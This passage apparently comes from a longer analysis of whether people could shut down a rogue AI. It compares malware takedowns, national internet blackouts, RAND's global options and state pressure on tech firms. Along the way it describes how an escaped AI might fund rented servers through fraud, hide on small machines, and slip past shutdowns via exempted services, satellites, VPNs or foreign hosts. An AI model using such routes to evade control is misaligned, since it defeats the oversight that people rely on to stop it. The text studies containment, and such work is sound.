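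The 5% figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast, since existing criminals would compete for the same victims and banks would respond to a sudden rise in fraud. If a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs about $210,000 a year, so each $100 million of such income would rent about 475 servers, or 3,800 chips, for a year. Mistral trained Large 4 on the same number of chips, though newer and faster ones. If each server handled a few dozen tasks at once, the agents could do well over 10,000 tasks at a time.

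That would be a formidable criminal organisation, and it would use less than a thousandth of the chips outside the five largest operators, but it would be far too small to take on a government directly. Its main strength would be its ability to grow. It would be most vulnerable through its finances, because an AI that rents its hardware stops when its money runs out. Authorities may find it easier to block the payments than to prevent the fraud, although eight-chip servers are an ordinary product with many legitimate customers.

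Some of METR's figures have probably changed. Gaming cards are likely to be a smaller share of the total now, after a year in which the stock of data-centre chips tripled. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models' success rate at replicating themselves rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years in controlled tests for the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute still thought them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can get into another company's computers, but that is easier than keeping a large model running there for months.

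### Three networks that authorities tried to remove

People who doubt that anyone could remove a widespread AI often compare it to malware. Police and security companies have spent years trying to remove malware, with different results in three of the best-known cases.

| | Conficker | GameOver Zeus | Emotet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected computers | 9 to 15 million, by estimates from January 2009 | 500,000 to 1 million in 2014 | Over 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 |
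| What the takedown achieved | From 2009, a coalition of companies and researchers cut the authors off from most of the network | In June 2014, police and companies from several countries took control of the network | In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers, and in April they removed the program from infected machines |
| What remained or came back | Nearly a million infected machines six years later | A new version within six weeks, on far fewer machines | A new version in November 2021, with about 130,000 machines by the following March |

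Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The coalition against it prevented its creators from giving it orders, but had much less success getting owners to clean their machines. Six years later, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found that national campaigns to help people remove the worm had made no visible difference. By then the attackers had abandoned the network, and the worm did almost nothing on the million computers that still carried it.

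The operators of GameOver Zeus used it to steal from bank accounts, and the American authorities estimated the losses at more than $100 million. About a month after the takedown, the authorities said they had freed nearly all the active machines from the criminals' control, but that the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%. They also charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the network, but he has stayed in Russia, where they cannot arrest him.

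Police were most thorough with Emotet, seizing the servers and deleting the program. It was gone for nearly ten months, until people who still had the code and the contacts rebuilt it using machines that another criminal network had already infected.

In all three cases, taking away the operators' control was much easier than removing every copy, and it was usually enough, because an infected computer that receives no orders does little harm. Authorities may have less success against a capable AI agent, which wouldn't need orders. Each copy could carry on with its own plans after police had seized the server it used to communicate with the others. A takedown like Emotet's might therefore stop the copies from coordinating but leave them with most of their abilities.

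Emotet's return also shows why it matters to catch the people responsible. If an AI directs itself, there may be nobody to arrest, and any surviving copy would have both the program and the skill to rebuild the network.

### Why a large model is harder to hide than a worm

A worm is small and idle most of the time. Conficker's file was well under a megabyte, so the half-byte version of Large 4 is more than half a million times larger. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, the worm would download in less than a second and the model in about 13 and a half hours. Companies that monitor their networks look for transfers this large because they can be a sign of data theft.

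Conficker spread to millions of computers because it could run on almost any Windows computer of its time. Few computers can run Large 4, and those that can are expensive. Their owners usually check that they are being used for their intended purpose. If a rogue AI took over an eight-chip server, the researchers who had booked it would notice their own jobs running slowly and complain. If the AI rented the server instead, the rent would be about $17,000 a month.

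It would also use a lot of electricity. Seventeen top gaming cards draw nearly 10 kilowatts at full load, about as much as three electric kettles running constantly. Over a month, they would use roughly 7,000 kilowatt-hours, about 30 times as much as a typical British home. Spreading the cards over 17 homes would make the extra use less obvious, but running a card at full load all month would still almost triple each household's electricity bill.

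These traces help only if somebody looks at them. Companies routinely overlook idle rented servers on their cloud bills, and a university may not question a busy computer in a department that does machine learning. The operators of a data centre with 10,000 chips would hardly notice eight more in use. A rogue copy would stand out less as people run more AI for ordinary reasons. A copy protected by a sympathetic government wouldn't need to hide.

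A model that isn't running leaves almost no trace. The 610-gigabyte file fits on a cheap portable hard drive, and someone could store it for ten years and then run it. Removing every copy of a published model is therefore about as hopeless as removing every copy of a film. But a stored model can't earn money, persuade anyone or break into anything. It has to run to gain any power, and to gain much it has to run on a great many chips, which makes its use of electricity and money hard to miss.

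This protection is weakest for small models. Lautier reports that Mistral promised a family of smaller models within a month, including one for laptops. A model that could run unnoticed on an ordinary laptop would have tens of millions of possible hosts, as Conficker did, and cutting off a few data centres would hardly affect it. For now, such models are much less capable than the largest ones. If they improve as quickly as open-weight models in general, a laptop may eventually run a model as capable as one that needs eight data-centre chips today. By then the models in data centres will presumably have improved too, and people could use them to look for copies on laptops.

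## What internet shutdowns show

Governments have often used the bluntest of the six off switches, cutting a whole network. An internet shutdown is a government-ordered cut in internet access across a region or country, or in access to a single service. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most the digital rights group and its partners have recorded in a year. In 2016 they found shutdowns in 28 countries, according to The Wire (2026).

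Most of these shutdowns were much smaller than a national blackout. The count includes blocks on individual messaging services, and the Internet Society (2026) reports that India's shutdowns are almost always regional, often affecting particular districts. National blackouts are better evidence about AI because they show how completely a state can isolate the computers on its territory and how long it will tolerate the consequences.

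### How a government cuts a country off

The internet consists of many thousands of networks that pass traffic to each other without a central switchboard. Each belongs to a phone company, a university, a cloud provider or some other organisation. Suppose a woman in Tehran opens a foreign website on her phone. The phone connects by radio to a mast, then looks up the website's name in the domain name system, a directory that converts names into numerical addresses. Her phone company passes the request to a network with a cable across the border. Networks work out where to send it next using the border gateway protocol, in which each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can reach.

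A government can interrupt this process at any stage, but it usually has to start by giving orders to the companies that run the networks. This is easiest when only a few companies control the country's international links. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) describes how Iran's traffic passes through two international gateways. A research institute runs one, mainly for universities, and the state telecoms company runs the other, which handles the vast majority of the traffic.

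The companies can carry out the order in several ways:

1. They can withdraw their routes, which means that they stop announcing their addresses. Within minutes, networks elsewhere have nowhere to send traffic for that country.
2. They can keep announcing the addresses but discard the traffic when it reaches the gateway.
3. They can block name look-ups, so that a phone can't find the address of a website. This is the weakest method, because anyone who already has the numerical address can still connect.
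4. They can switch off mobile data but leave phone calls and home broadband working.

Iran used to combine the first two methods and has since moved to the second. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured the share of the country's address blocks that remained visible to the rest of the world. During a shutdown in 2019, the share fell from 85% to 55%. In 2026 it hardly changed, although almost no traffic was getting through. According to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026), the authorities discarded traffic at the gateway because this let them exempt approved people and organisations, whereas withdrawing the routes would have cut off everybody.

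### Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran

| Blackout | Time to take effect | What remained | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | About 20 minutes for most routes | Roughly a tenth of the country's networks | 5 days |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | About an hour | About 1% of normal connectivity | 2 days |
| Iran, January 2026 | Just over two hours | Almost no traffic | Nearly 3 weeks |
| Iran, February 2026 | About a day at most | Under 1% of normal traffic | 88 days |

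Egypt's main internet providers cut off their customers shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011 by withdrawing about 3,500 routes, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at about $90 million. The blackout didn't keep Mubarak in power, and he resigned nine days after it ended.

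In Afghanistan, the Taliban had already cut fibre-optic connections in several provinces, saying they wanted to prevent immorality. On 29 September 2025 the whole country went offline. Phone calls depended on the same fibre network, so most phones stopped working too, and airlines cancelled flights to Kabul. Service returned two days later.

The best measurements come from Iran. On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, internet traffic fell by nearly 90% in half an hour and had almost stopped by 18:45 UTC, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*. The authorities also blocked international phone calls. Even the National Information Network, a domestic network built so that Iran could function without the outside world, was disrupted for long periods.

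Iran cut itself off from the internet again after American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February. VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026) reports that NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, called this the longest national blackout it had recorded. When the authorities began to restore access on 26 May, traffic recovered that day to only 40% of the year's peak, and Cloudflare (2026) found that 91.6% of web requests came from Tehran.

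Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a country is connected to the internet. Before Iran's blackouts, internet scans found about 935,000 Iranian computers that answered. At the lowest point of the second blackout, they found about 10,000. The number then rose sevenfold weeks before access returned, and after the blackout it settled at more than three times the original level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of the new computers didn't exist. Equipment at Iran's gateway was sending identical empty replies, including from addresses that can't belong to any computer.

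Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka don't establish why the equipment sent these replies. But anyone who used such scans to check that a region was isolated could have wrongly concluded that it was reconnecting. If the region contained a rogue AI, it would be more dangerous to conclude that it was isolated when it wasn't, and checking for that mistake would take several independent kinds of measurement.

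Many shutdowns affect only mobile data. In 2022 Iran cut off mobile users in the evenings and reconnected them later, a practice Madory describes as an internet curfew. A curfew is meant to make a shutdown cheaper, so that a government can keep it up for longer. Access Now (2026) links widespread disruptions in Russia to alleged drone threats and major political events. The Russian cuts have mostly affected phones, and officials have drawn up a list of approved services, such as banking and government websites, that are supposed to keep working.

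Shutting down mobile networks can stop a crowd from organising or a drone from using them to navigate. It would do very little to an AI in a data centre, which connects to the internet through fixed cables. The AI would lose some of its users during the shutdown but could still reach other computers.

### Who stays connected, and what it costs

Almost every blackout has exceptions. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) reports that some Iranians have unrestricted access through what they call white SIM cards, and that the human rights group Freedom House describes a "two-tier" system in which a limited group keeps its connection. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of the machines still reachable through the gateway in the second blackout belonged to mobile operators' core networks, hosting companies and the state's backbone network.

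Although these exceptions are few, they matter for AI because governments exempt the services they most need, and an AI that people depend on heavily would probably be running some of them. If an AI managed payments for the central bank, the bank would ask for an exemption, and the AI would stay connected too, even if nobody had decided to protect it.

Some services also escape shutdowns because their traffic never passes through the country's gateway. About 98% of the routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, led to its equipment abroad, so it remained visible throughout the second blackout. SabaIdea, which runs Iranian video sites, used a foreign delivery network for five of its 15 address blocks, and Iran couldn't block those five without disrupting the network's other customers. A cloud-hosted AI with computers in several countries would likewise stay online for everyone outside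 the country that cut itself off.

Satellites offer another way round a national gateway. SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, has worked in Iran for more than three years without a licence. A United Nations board strongly urged Norway, which shares responsibility for Starlink's international registration, to have the service disabled in Iran, but Madory notes that the board can't enforce its decisions. Iran may have had more success on the ground. The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests* reports a senior official's claim that the authorities disabled terminals in January, though the official didn't specify how.

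Fewer than 1% of Iranians could reportedly use Starlink during the January blackout, according to Cybernews' *Iran claims it knocked Starlink offline, warns satellites are now military targets*. A government trying to stop a protest can ignore so small a minority because most people still can't coordinate. But if it were trying to contain an AI, a single working terminal might be enough for the AI to send instructions abroad. The terminal would be much less useful for moving a large model. At 20 megabits a second, a plausible upload speed for a satellite terminal, sending the 610-gigabyte version of Mistral's Large 4 would take nearly three days.

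The most obvious limit on a shutdown is its economic cost. VOA reports that the Iranian government put the direct losses at tens of millions of dollars a day and acknowledged that many online businesses couldn't survive more than three weeks. Even $20 million a day would add up to nearly $1.8 billion over 88 days. Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert* reports that Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice-president, later declared the shutdowns a failure that had done more harm to the economy than good in the war or against the protests.

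Iran's government kept its population offline for 88 days, and accepted the losses when it thought its survival was at stake. People who think society's dependence on the internet would protect an AI often assume that no government would accept losses on this scale. A government that felt equally threatened by an AI might do the same as Iran's. An elected government would find it harder, because its voters and companies could punish it, and because the danger from an AI might be less obvious than the danger from a crowd in the street.

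The national cases are convincing evidence that a determined state can disconnect most of its people from the internet within hours, at least if a few companies control the country's international connections. These governments didn't need to know what any particular computer was doing, so a shutdown is an attractive option against an AI that nobody can locate, as long as isolating it is enough.

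### A computer without a network keeps running

An internet shutdown cuts access between machines, but it doesn't stop a machine that still has power. Iran designed its domestic network to keep many of the country's servers connected to each other during a blackout. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka couldn't see that network from outside, so they could measure how isolated Iran was but not how much its computers were doing.

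Even a modest computer can do a lot of work offline in 88 days. The desktop on which Hugging Face's staff ran Large 4 produced about 15 tokens a second, so in that time it could write about 114 million tokens, or some 85 million words. Most of that work would have no effect on anyone until the connection returned, but an AI that was only waiting for the blackout to end would lose very little.

What a shutdown does to an AI therefore depends on where the AI is running:

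| Location of the AI | What a national shutdown takes away | What the AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | Its users and targets in that country | Its computers, and the rest of the world |
| In a data centre inside the country | Foreign users, targets and computers | Power, and probably some domestic connections |
| Copies in several countries | Contact with the copies inside the country | Every copy, each running separately |

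This isolation can still be very valuable. An AI that can't reach its users can't persuade them or earn money from them, and if it can't reach other computers, it can't break into them or copy itself onto them. In Emerson's terms, it can no longer supply what people depend on, so it loses most of its power while it is cut off.

Cutting the network can also disable more precise ways of switching off an AI. Engineers usually control servers remotely, over the same network that everyone else uses. If a government cut off a data centre to isolate an AI, the company running it might no longer be able to end its processes, close its account or see what it was doing. Somebody would have to go to the building, or the company would need a separate control line exempt from the shutdown, which would be one more exception for the AI to exploit.

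Disconnecting a computer from the network does not stop it from running unless its chips depend on that connection. Otherwise, stopping it means ending its programs or cutting its power. Under the licensing scheme that the Center for a New American Security proposed for AI chips, disconnection would eventually stop a chip too if it had to renew its licence over the network every few days.

In September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, an Iranian deputy communications minister, warned that Starlink was weakening the state's control of the internet. He said, "If this continues, in the next crisis we may be forced to cut electricity" (Gulf News, *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran’s internet-control playbook*, 2026). Digital Impact Lab points out in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) that a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, and that Starlink terminals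 with batteries or generators might stay online. The lab interprets the remark as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals.

A national power cut would have much the same weakness against an AI, because large data centres also have backup power. A government would do better to send people to cut the power at the data centre running the AI, but it would need to know which one that was.

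### Three ways to fight a rogue AI everywhere

National shutdowns leave the rest of the internet working. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three possible responses to an AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, the research organisation that ran the exercise in which officials faced a rogue AI. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

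Vermeer considers only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, although he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy. He also assumes that the AI threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintainers. Sceptics would say that surviving without maintainers is the ability an AI is least likely to have. If the AI still needed technicians and spare parts, people could contain it and wait for its machines to fail.

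Vermeer discusses three ways to shut down the internet. The first is to make the largest networks withdraw their routes, as Egypt's providers did. A few companies, known as Tier 1 providers, form the backbone of the internet, and nearly all of it would become unreachable if they all withdrew their routes at once. But the United States would have to control nearly all of these companies simultaneously, and most of them are probably based in other countries. Monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might also find other routes through smaller networks.

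The second way is to attack the domain name system, the internet's address directory. Thirteen root servers sit at the top of this directory. They are run by 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this might be the easier option, because the US government has most of the operators on its territory and is on good terms with the rest. The attack would take effect slowly, because many other computers keep copies of the directory, but he expects most look-ups to fail after about a day.

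The directory exists mainly for people, who find names easier to remember than numbers. An AI could store the numerical addresses it needed and keep working without the directory. An attack on the directory might therefore cut off most of the world's population while hardly affecting the AI.

The third way is to disconnect the cables. Networks exchange much of their traffic in shared buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry most of the traffic between continents. There are more than 1,000 active exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, which he considers physically impossible in any reasonable time. Large companies have private cables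 that bypass the exchanges, and satellites would still work.

Losing a few internet cables may hardly matter outside the region they serve. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have threatened the cables under the Strait of Hormuz, but the International Cable Protection Committee says these carry less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth. Damage to them would mainly affect the region.

Vermeer concludes that any of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine and coordinate that work without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control, military systems and the controls of power and water plants.

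A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At its full strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could be enough to destroy small electronic components. Unlike an internet shutdown, a pulse could therefore stop an AI's computers permanently.

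The strongest effects of each explosion cover a fairly small area, about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the Earth's land. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be built similarly. Nobody knows how many computers would survive, because the only way to find out is to set off a weapon.

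Longer wires pick up more of the pulse, so power lines and other long cables are particularly vulnerable. The attack might damage the electricity grid more than the computers it was meant to destroy. Losing the grid would eventually cut off the AI's power too, but people would be without electricity when they most needed to organise a defence. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover before people did.

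Other countries also could not tell such an attack from the start of a nuclear war unless the United States had warned them and they believed the warning. Vermeer thinks it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for a successful attack would hold. He suggests that people could just cut off the power if they knew which data centres the AI was using.

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that could spread from computer to computer as the rogue AI had. "Digital vermin" would use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative, and nobody has shown that either would work.

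The hunter would have one large advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power a little at a time. But the hunter would be hard to control. If its makers restricted it too tightly, it might lose to an opponent with no restrictions, and if they restricted it too little, it might go rogue as well. Digital vermin would also slow down other people's computers, and an off switch built into the vermin would give the rogue AI a way to disable them.

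These options can also interfere with each other. Vermeer suggests first using specialised AI to hunt down the rogue AI, then shutting down the internet to stop any surviving copies from spreading. If the shutdown came first, the specialised AI couldn't reach copies on disconnected networks. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy the data centres that gave the specialised AI its advantage.

### From one country to the whole world

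The Iranian government could cut off about 90 million people because it could give orders to every important carrier in the country. Nobody has that authority over all the world's carriers, so successful national shutdowns are poor evidence that one government could shut down the global internet. Vermeer's analysis gives good reasons to think it couldn't.

Governments could instead each cut off their own country's internet from the rest of the world on an agreed day. The internet would break up into national networks, so copies of an AI in different countries would lose most of their contact with each other and find it very hard to spread across borders. No government would need to control a foreign company. Vermeer doesn't examine this idea in detail, but he concludes that planning before a crisis could make coordinated national responses possible, and that these might work better than one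 country acting alone.

The plan could still work if a few countries refused. If every other country cut its links, those that stayed open could exchange traffic only with each other, apart from satellite connections. A more serious problem is that the governments with the most practice at national shutdowns have little of the world's AI hardware. Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, which has never had a national internet shutdown and has many more international links than Iran's two gateways. American officials would have to attempt their first shutdown during a crisis, without the years of preparation Iran had.

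A global shutdown would probably also cost more than the sum of separate national shutdowns. When Iran was offline, foreign banks, suppliers and engineers were still working normally, and Iran had a functioning internet to rejoin. If every country went offline together, none would have these advantages. Engineers repairing a network in one country would have trouble getting software or advice from another. With good preparation, the world might manage this for a day or two, but 88 days would be much harder.

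During a worldwide shutdown, each government would still have to find and turn off the machines on its territory that were running the AI. Every day of searching would make it harder to keep the internet off. When the internet came back on, any copy the searchers had missed could start spreading again.

If people already know which data centres an AI is using, they can disconnect just those buildings. Iran's filtering let approved users through and blocked everyone else. A government could do the reverse and block only the addresses of a few data centres. But selective filtering is easier to evade. Aref complained that Iranians had defeated the state's controls with virtual private networks, which disguise where traffic is going, and an AI with access to one computer outside the block could do the same. Unplugging the building's cables would be safer and would take a few technicians an afternoon.

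## What state control over technology firms shows

A government that wants to isolate a data centre can usually order the owner to do it, and even very large owners usually obey. The biggest technology firms have far more money, data and computing power than a rogue AI would start with, yet governments still fine them, block their plans and ban their products. If these firms can't defy a state, a newly escaped AI presumably can't either.

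In 2020 Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, planned to raise about $34.5 billion in a single share sale, but Chinese regulators stopped the sale two days before trading was due to start. The agents in METR's replication scenario would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from fraud, so they would need decades to collect as much. Ant's case goes further than Lee's argument about starting resources, because it implies that even an AI that had grown as rich as Ant would still have to obey somebody.

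But a state's success against large opponents may not carry over to small ones, which can be much harder to remove. A state may be able to control a large firm because the firm is conspicuous and has a great deal to lose. Whether the argument applies to AI depends on how states control firms and whether the same methods would work on a program.

### Barlow's cyberspace and the people in it

People had a similar argument about the early internet. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the online civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in protest against a new American telecoms law that punished indecent language on the internet. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the world's governments (Barlow, 1996). He wrote that their legal ideas about property and identity were based on matter, and that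 "There is no matter here." He argued that physical coercion couldn't keep order among online identities because they had no bodies.

Near the end of his declaration, Barlow conceded that internet users would still "consent to your rule over our bodies". This undermines most of what came before, since everybody who used the internet had a body. The email in which Barlow sent out the declaration gave the name and phone number of his hotel in Cannes and the dates and cities of his next stops, so a government that wanted to arrest him would have known where to find him.

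Barlow's description fits an AI better than it fit him, because an AI has no body to arrest, but an AI still needs chips. Barlow also wrote that people could reproduce anything the mind created "infinitely at no cost". That is nearly true of a song, but running each additional copy of an AI model costs money.

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu gave the best-known reply in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* According to Movius (2007), their main argument is that national governments still regulate the internet through coercion and control over local intermediaries. An intermediary is any company between the person who publishes something and the person who reads it, such as a phone company, an internet provider or a credit card company. The Los Angeles Times' *The Internet Meets Its Match* adds that governments can threaten to confiscate a multinational's local assets.

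Gannon's *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway* recounts the book's example of a French court case against the American company Yahoo over auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it couldn't tell where its visitors were, so it would have to obey every country's laws at once. During the case, technology for locating users improved, and the court ruled against the company. Yahoo had assets in France, and it removed the auctions from its sites everywhere.

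Another example is Sealand, an offshore platform whose operators hosted websites that no country's laws were supposed to reach. They found they still needed card companies to take their customers' payments, and phone, satellite and internet companies to carry their data. Any of these companies could refuse, and a government could pressure all of them without going near the platform.

The book's most interesting example for AI is Jon Postel, an engineer who helped run the early internet. In the late 1990s, during a dispute over who should manage the domain name system, he told the administrators of the root servers to take instructions from his computer, and almost all of them did. For about a week, he controlled one of the most important parts of the internet without an army or a fortune. He backed down after senior White House officials threatened him with serious legal consequences. A program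 in his position would have had no career or liberty to lose, so the officials would have had to pressure the administrators who were following its instructions.

Goldsmith and Wu admit that some people will always evade government restrictions. They compare internet controls with speed limits, which many drivers break but which still slow traffic. "Government controls need not be perfect to be effective," they write. In China, censorship doesn't end all discussion of democracy, but it puts any democratic movement at a serious disadvantage.

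Imperfect controls would still limit an AI whose power came from having many users or a large income, because they would reduce both. They would work badly against an AI that could do great harm from one computer, for example by helping somebody make a dangerous virus. Stopping nine out of ten copies of such an AI might not be enough, because the remaining copy could still do that harm.

### Whether technology firms rival states

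A newer version of the argument concerns companies more than the internet itself. In 2021 Ian Bremmer, who runs the political consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that a few technology companies were starting to rival governments. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he said that states had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years, and that the internet could end this system.

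Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied that states were still likely to prevail over technology companies. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces his main reasons. In an emergency, people turn to their government, not to the head of Apple. Companies have privileges such as limited liability only because governments granted them. Only states can use force legitimately. And Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

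Several of these reasons concern privileges that a rogue AI wouldn't have and so couldn't lose. The Huawei example applies best to a rogue AI, because every AI needs chips. But Huawei survived with the Chinese state's support, and by 2025 Bremmer was citing its CloudMatrix 384 chip cluster as evidence that China could still compete. Cutting off the supply of chips gained the United States some years, and would probably gain more time against an AI that had no state to help it build its own.

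In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) revised his forecast. He now thought the Chinese state had won completely, while in the United States technology companies increasingly shaped national policy. His main example was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Donald Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024, and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies. In *Tech bros are facing the end of the 'technipolar moment'*, Wooldridge (2025) answered that the industry's political influence was weak despite its support for Trump. Within weeks Musk had left the government and quarrelled with Trump, who threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies. This supported Wooldridge's view, at least in Musk's case.

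### How China and Brazil got their way

The Chinese authorities stopped Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, with a single paragraph. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), dated 3 November, says that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for a listing because regulators had called in its controller and top executives for an interview and the rules on financial technology were changing. Hackett (2020), in *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial's record-setting IPO*, thought the suspension removed any doubt about "who calls the shots in China".

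Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had also founded the online retailer Alibaba. Regulators raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. On 10 April 2021 they fined it 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to choose between its sites and its rivals'. Alibaba said it accepted the fine "with sincerity". Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021) reports that the fine equalled 4% of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019. The law allowed up to 10%, so the fine could have exceeded 45 billion yuan.

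DW's *China* (2023) reports that Jack Ma's share of the votes in Ant Group was to fall from over 50% to 6.2%. In July 2023, Chinese authorities fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*, took the fine as a sign that the crackdown was over.

Over nearly three years, the authorities changed who controlled Ant and how it behaved without ever having to switch off its payment service. This approach works well for disciplining a firm, but it would be much less useful against a rogue AI. If nobody at the company controls the AI, transferring the shareholders' votes to somebody else doesn't change what the AI does.

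Brazil had to cut off access to Musk's social network, X. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on the country's Supreme Court, ordered X to block certain accounts, and X refused. In August X said de Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. ABC News' *X announces suspension of Brazil operations* reports that the company removed all its remaining staff from the country but kept the service available.

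X had withdrawn its staff from Brazil but kept its service running there. According to DW, Brazilian law requires every internet company to have a representative in the country who can receive court orders and act on them. Withdrawing its staff therefore gave de Moraes a reason to suspend X, which he did on 30 August.

The court enforced the suspension through other companies, as Goldsmith and Wu would have expected. Internet providers blocked X, but Musk's Starlink told the regulator it wouldn't until de Moraes released its bank accounts, which he had frozen to make it cover X's fines. ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X* reports that Starlink then gave in while its assets were still frozen. The court later took 18.35 million reais from X's and Starlink's accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts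 following R$18.35 M transfer* (2024).

At first, people could get around Brazil's block on X through Cloudflare, Fastly and other content delivery networks. JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024) reports that the court ordered the regulator to act against these networks. Individuals who used a virtual private network to reach X risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day.

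De Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, 39 days after imposing it. X had blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid its fines, which Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024) puts at 28.6 million reais, or $5.1 million. The suspension worked because X wanted to return to Brazil. Musk could easily afford the fines, but losing the country's users probably mattered more, since ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* gives estimates of 20 to 40 million.

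### Telegram and Starlink

Russia had less success with the messaging service Telegram. In April 2018 a Russian court ordered a block after Telegram refused to give the security services a way to decrypt users' messages. Telegram rented servers from large cloud companies abroad and switched to a new IP address when the Russian regulator blocked the old one. The regulator then blocked more than 15 million addresses, which disrupted shops, games and other services that shared them. Most Russians could still use Telegram, and government bodies kept posting there. Russia lifted the ban in June 2020.

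A rogue AI could move between rented servers in the same way, but it would need hosts willing to keep it. Telegram was a lawful business in the countries where it rented servers, so its hosts could serve it openly. Hosts would have good reason to close the accounts of an AI that several governments were hunting. Russia also had only crude blocking tools in 2018. It has since installed better filtering equipment in its carriers' networks, and in early 2026 it began slowing Telegram down again.

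France put pressure on Telegram by arresting its founder, Pavel Durov, when his plane landed near Paris in August 2024. Judges then opened a formal investigation into his responsibility for crimes that people had committed using the service. A month later Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if they made a valid legal request. Durov played down the change, but his arrest seems to have achieved more than blocking 15 million internet addresses did. Durov had the power to change Telegram's rules, though, while the founder of a company whose AI had gone rogue might be just as frightened of prison but unable to make the AI do anything.

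Ukraine's experience with Starlink is the best example of a company having power over a state. When Russia invaded in February 2022, SpaceX sent thousands of terminals within days and kept the country online. Months later, according to Bremmer, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea so that submarine drones could attack Russian naval forces there. Musk refused because he worried about escalation, and the Pentagon couldn't change his mind.

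In Bremmer's account, the Pentagon asked Musk and didn't order him, although Bremmer presents this as a private citizen overruling governments. American law lets the government compel companies to supply the armed forces, but the government chose not to try this for another country's operation. The episode is therefore better evidence about Ukraine than about the United States, since it was Ukraine that had no legal authority over SpaceX and no other satellite network of similar quality. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which made the service less dependent on Musk's goodwill.

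SpaceX gained power over Ukraine because the Ukrainian army needed Starlink and couldn't replace it during the war. The company used no weapons to gain this power, and no one has shown that it planned to gain it. An AI that ran a comparable service could make a government similarly dependent, though the government could still threaten the company that owned it.

### AI companies under government pressure

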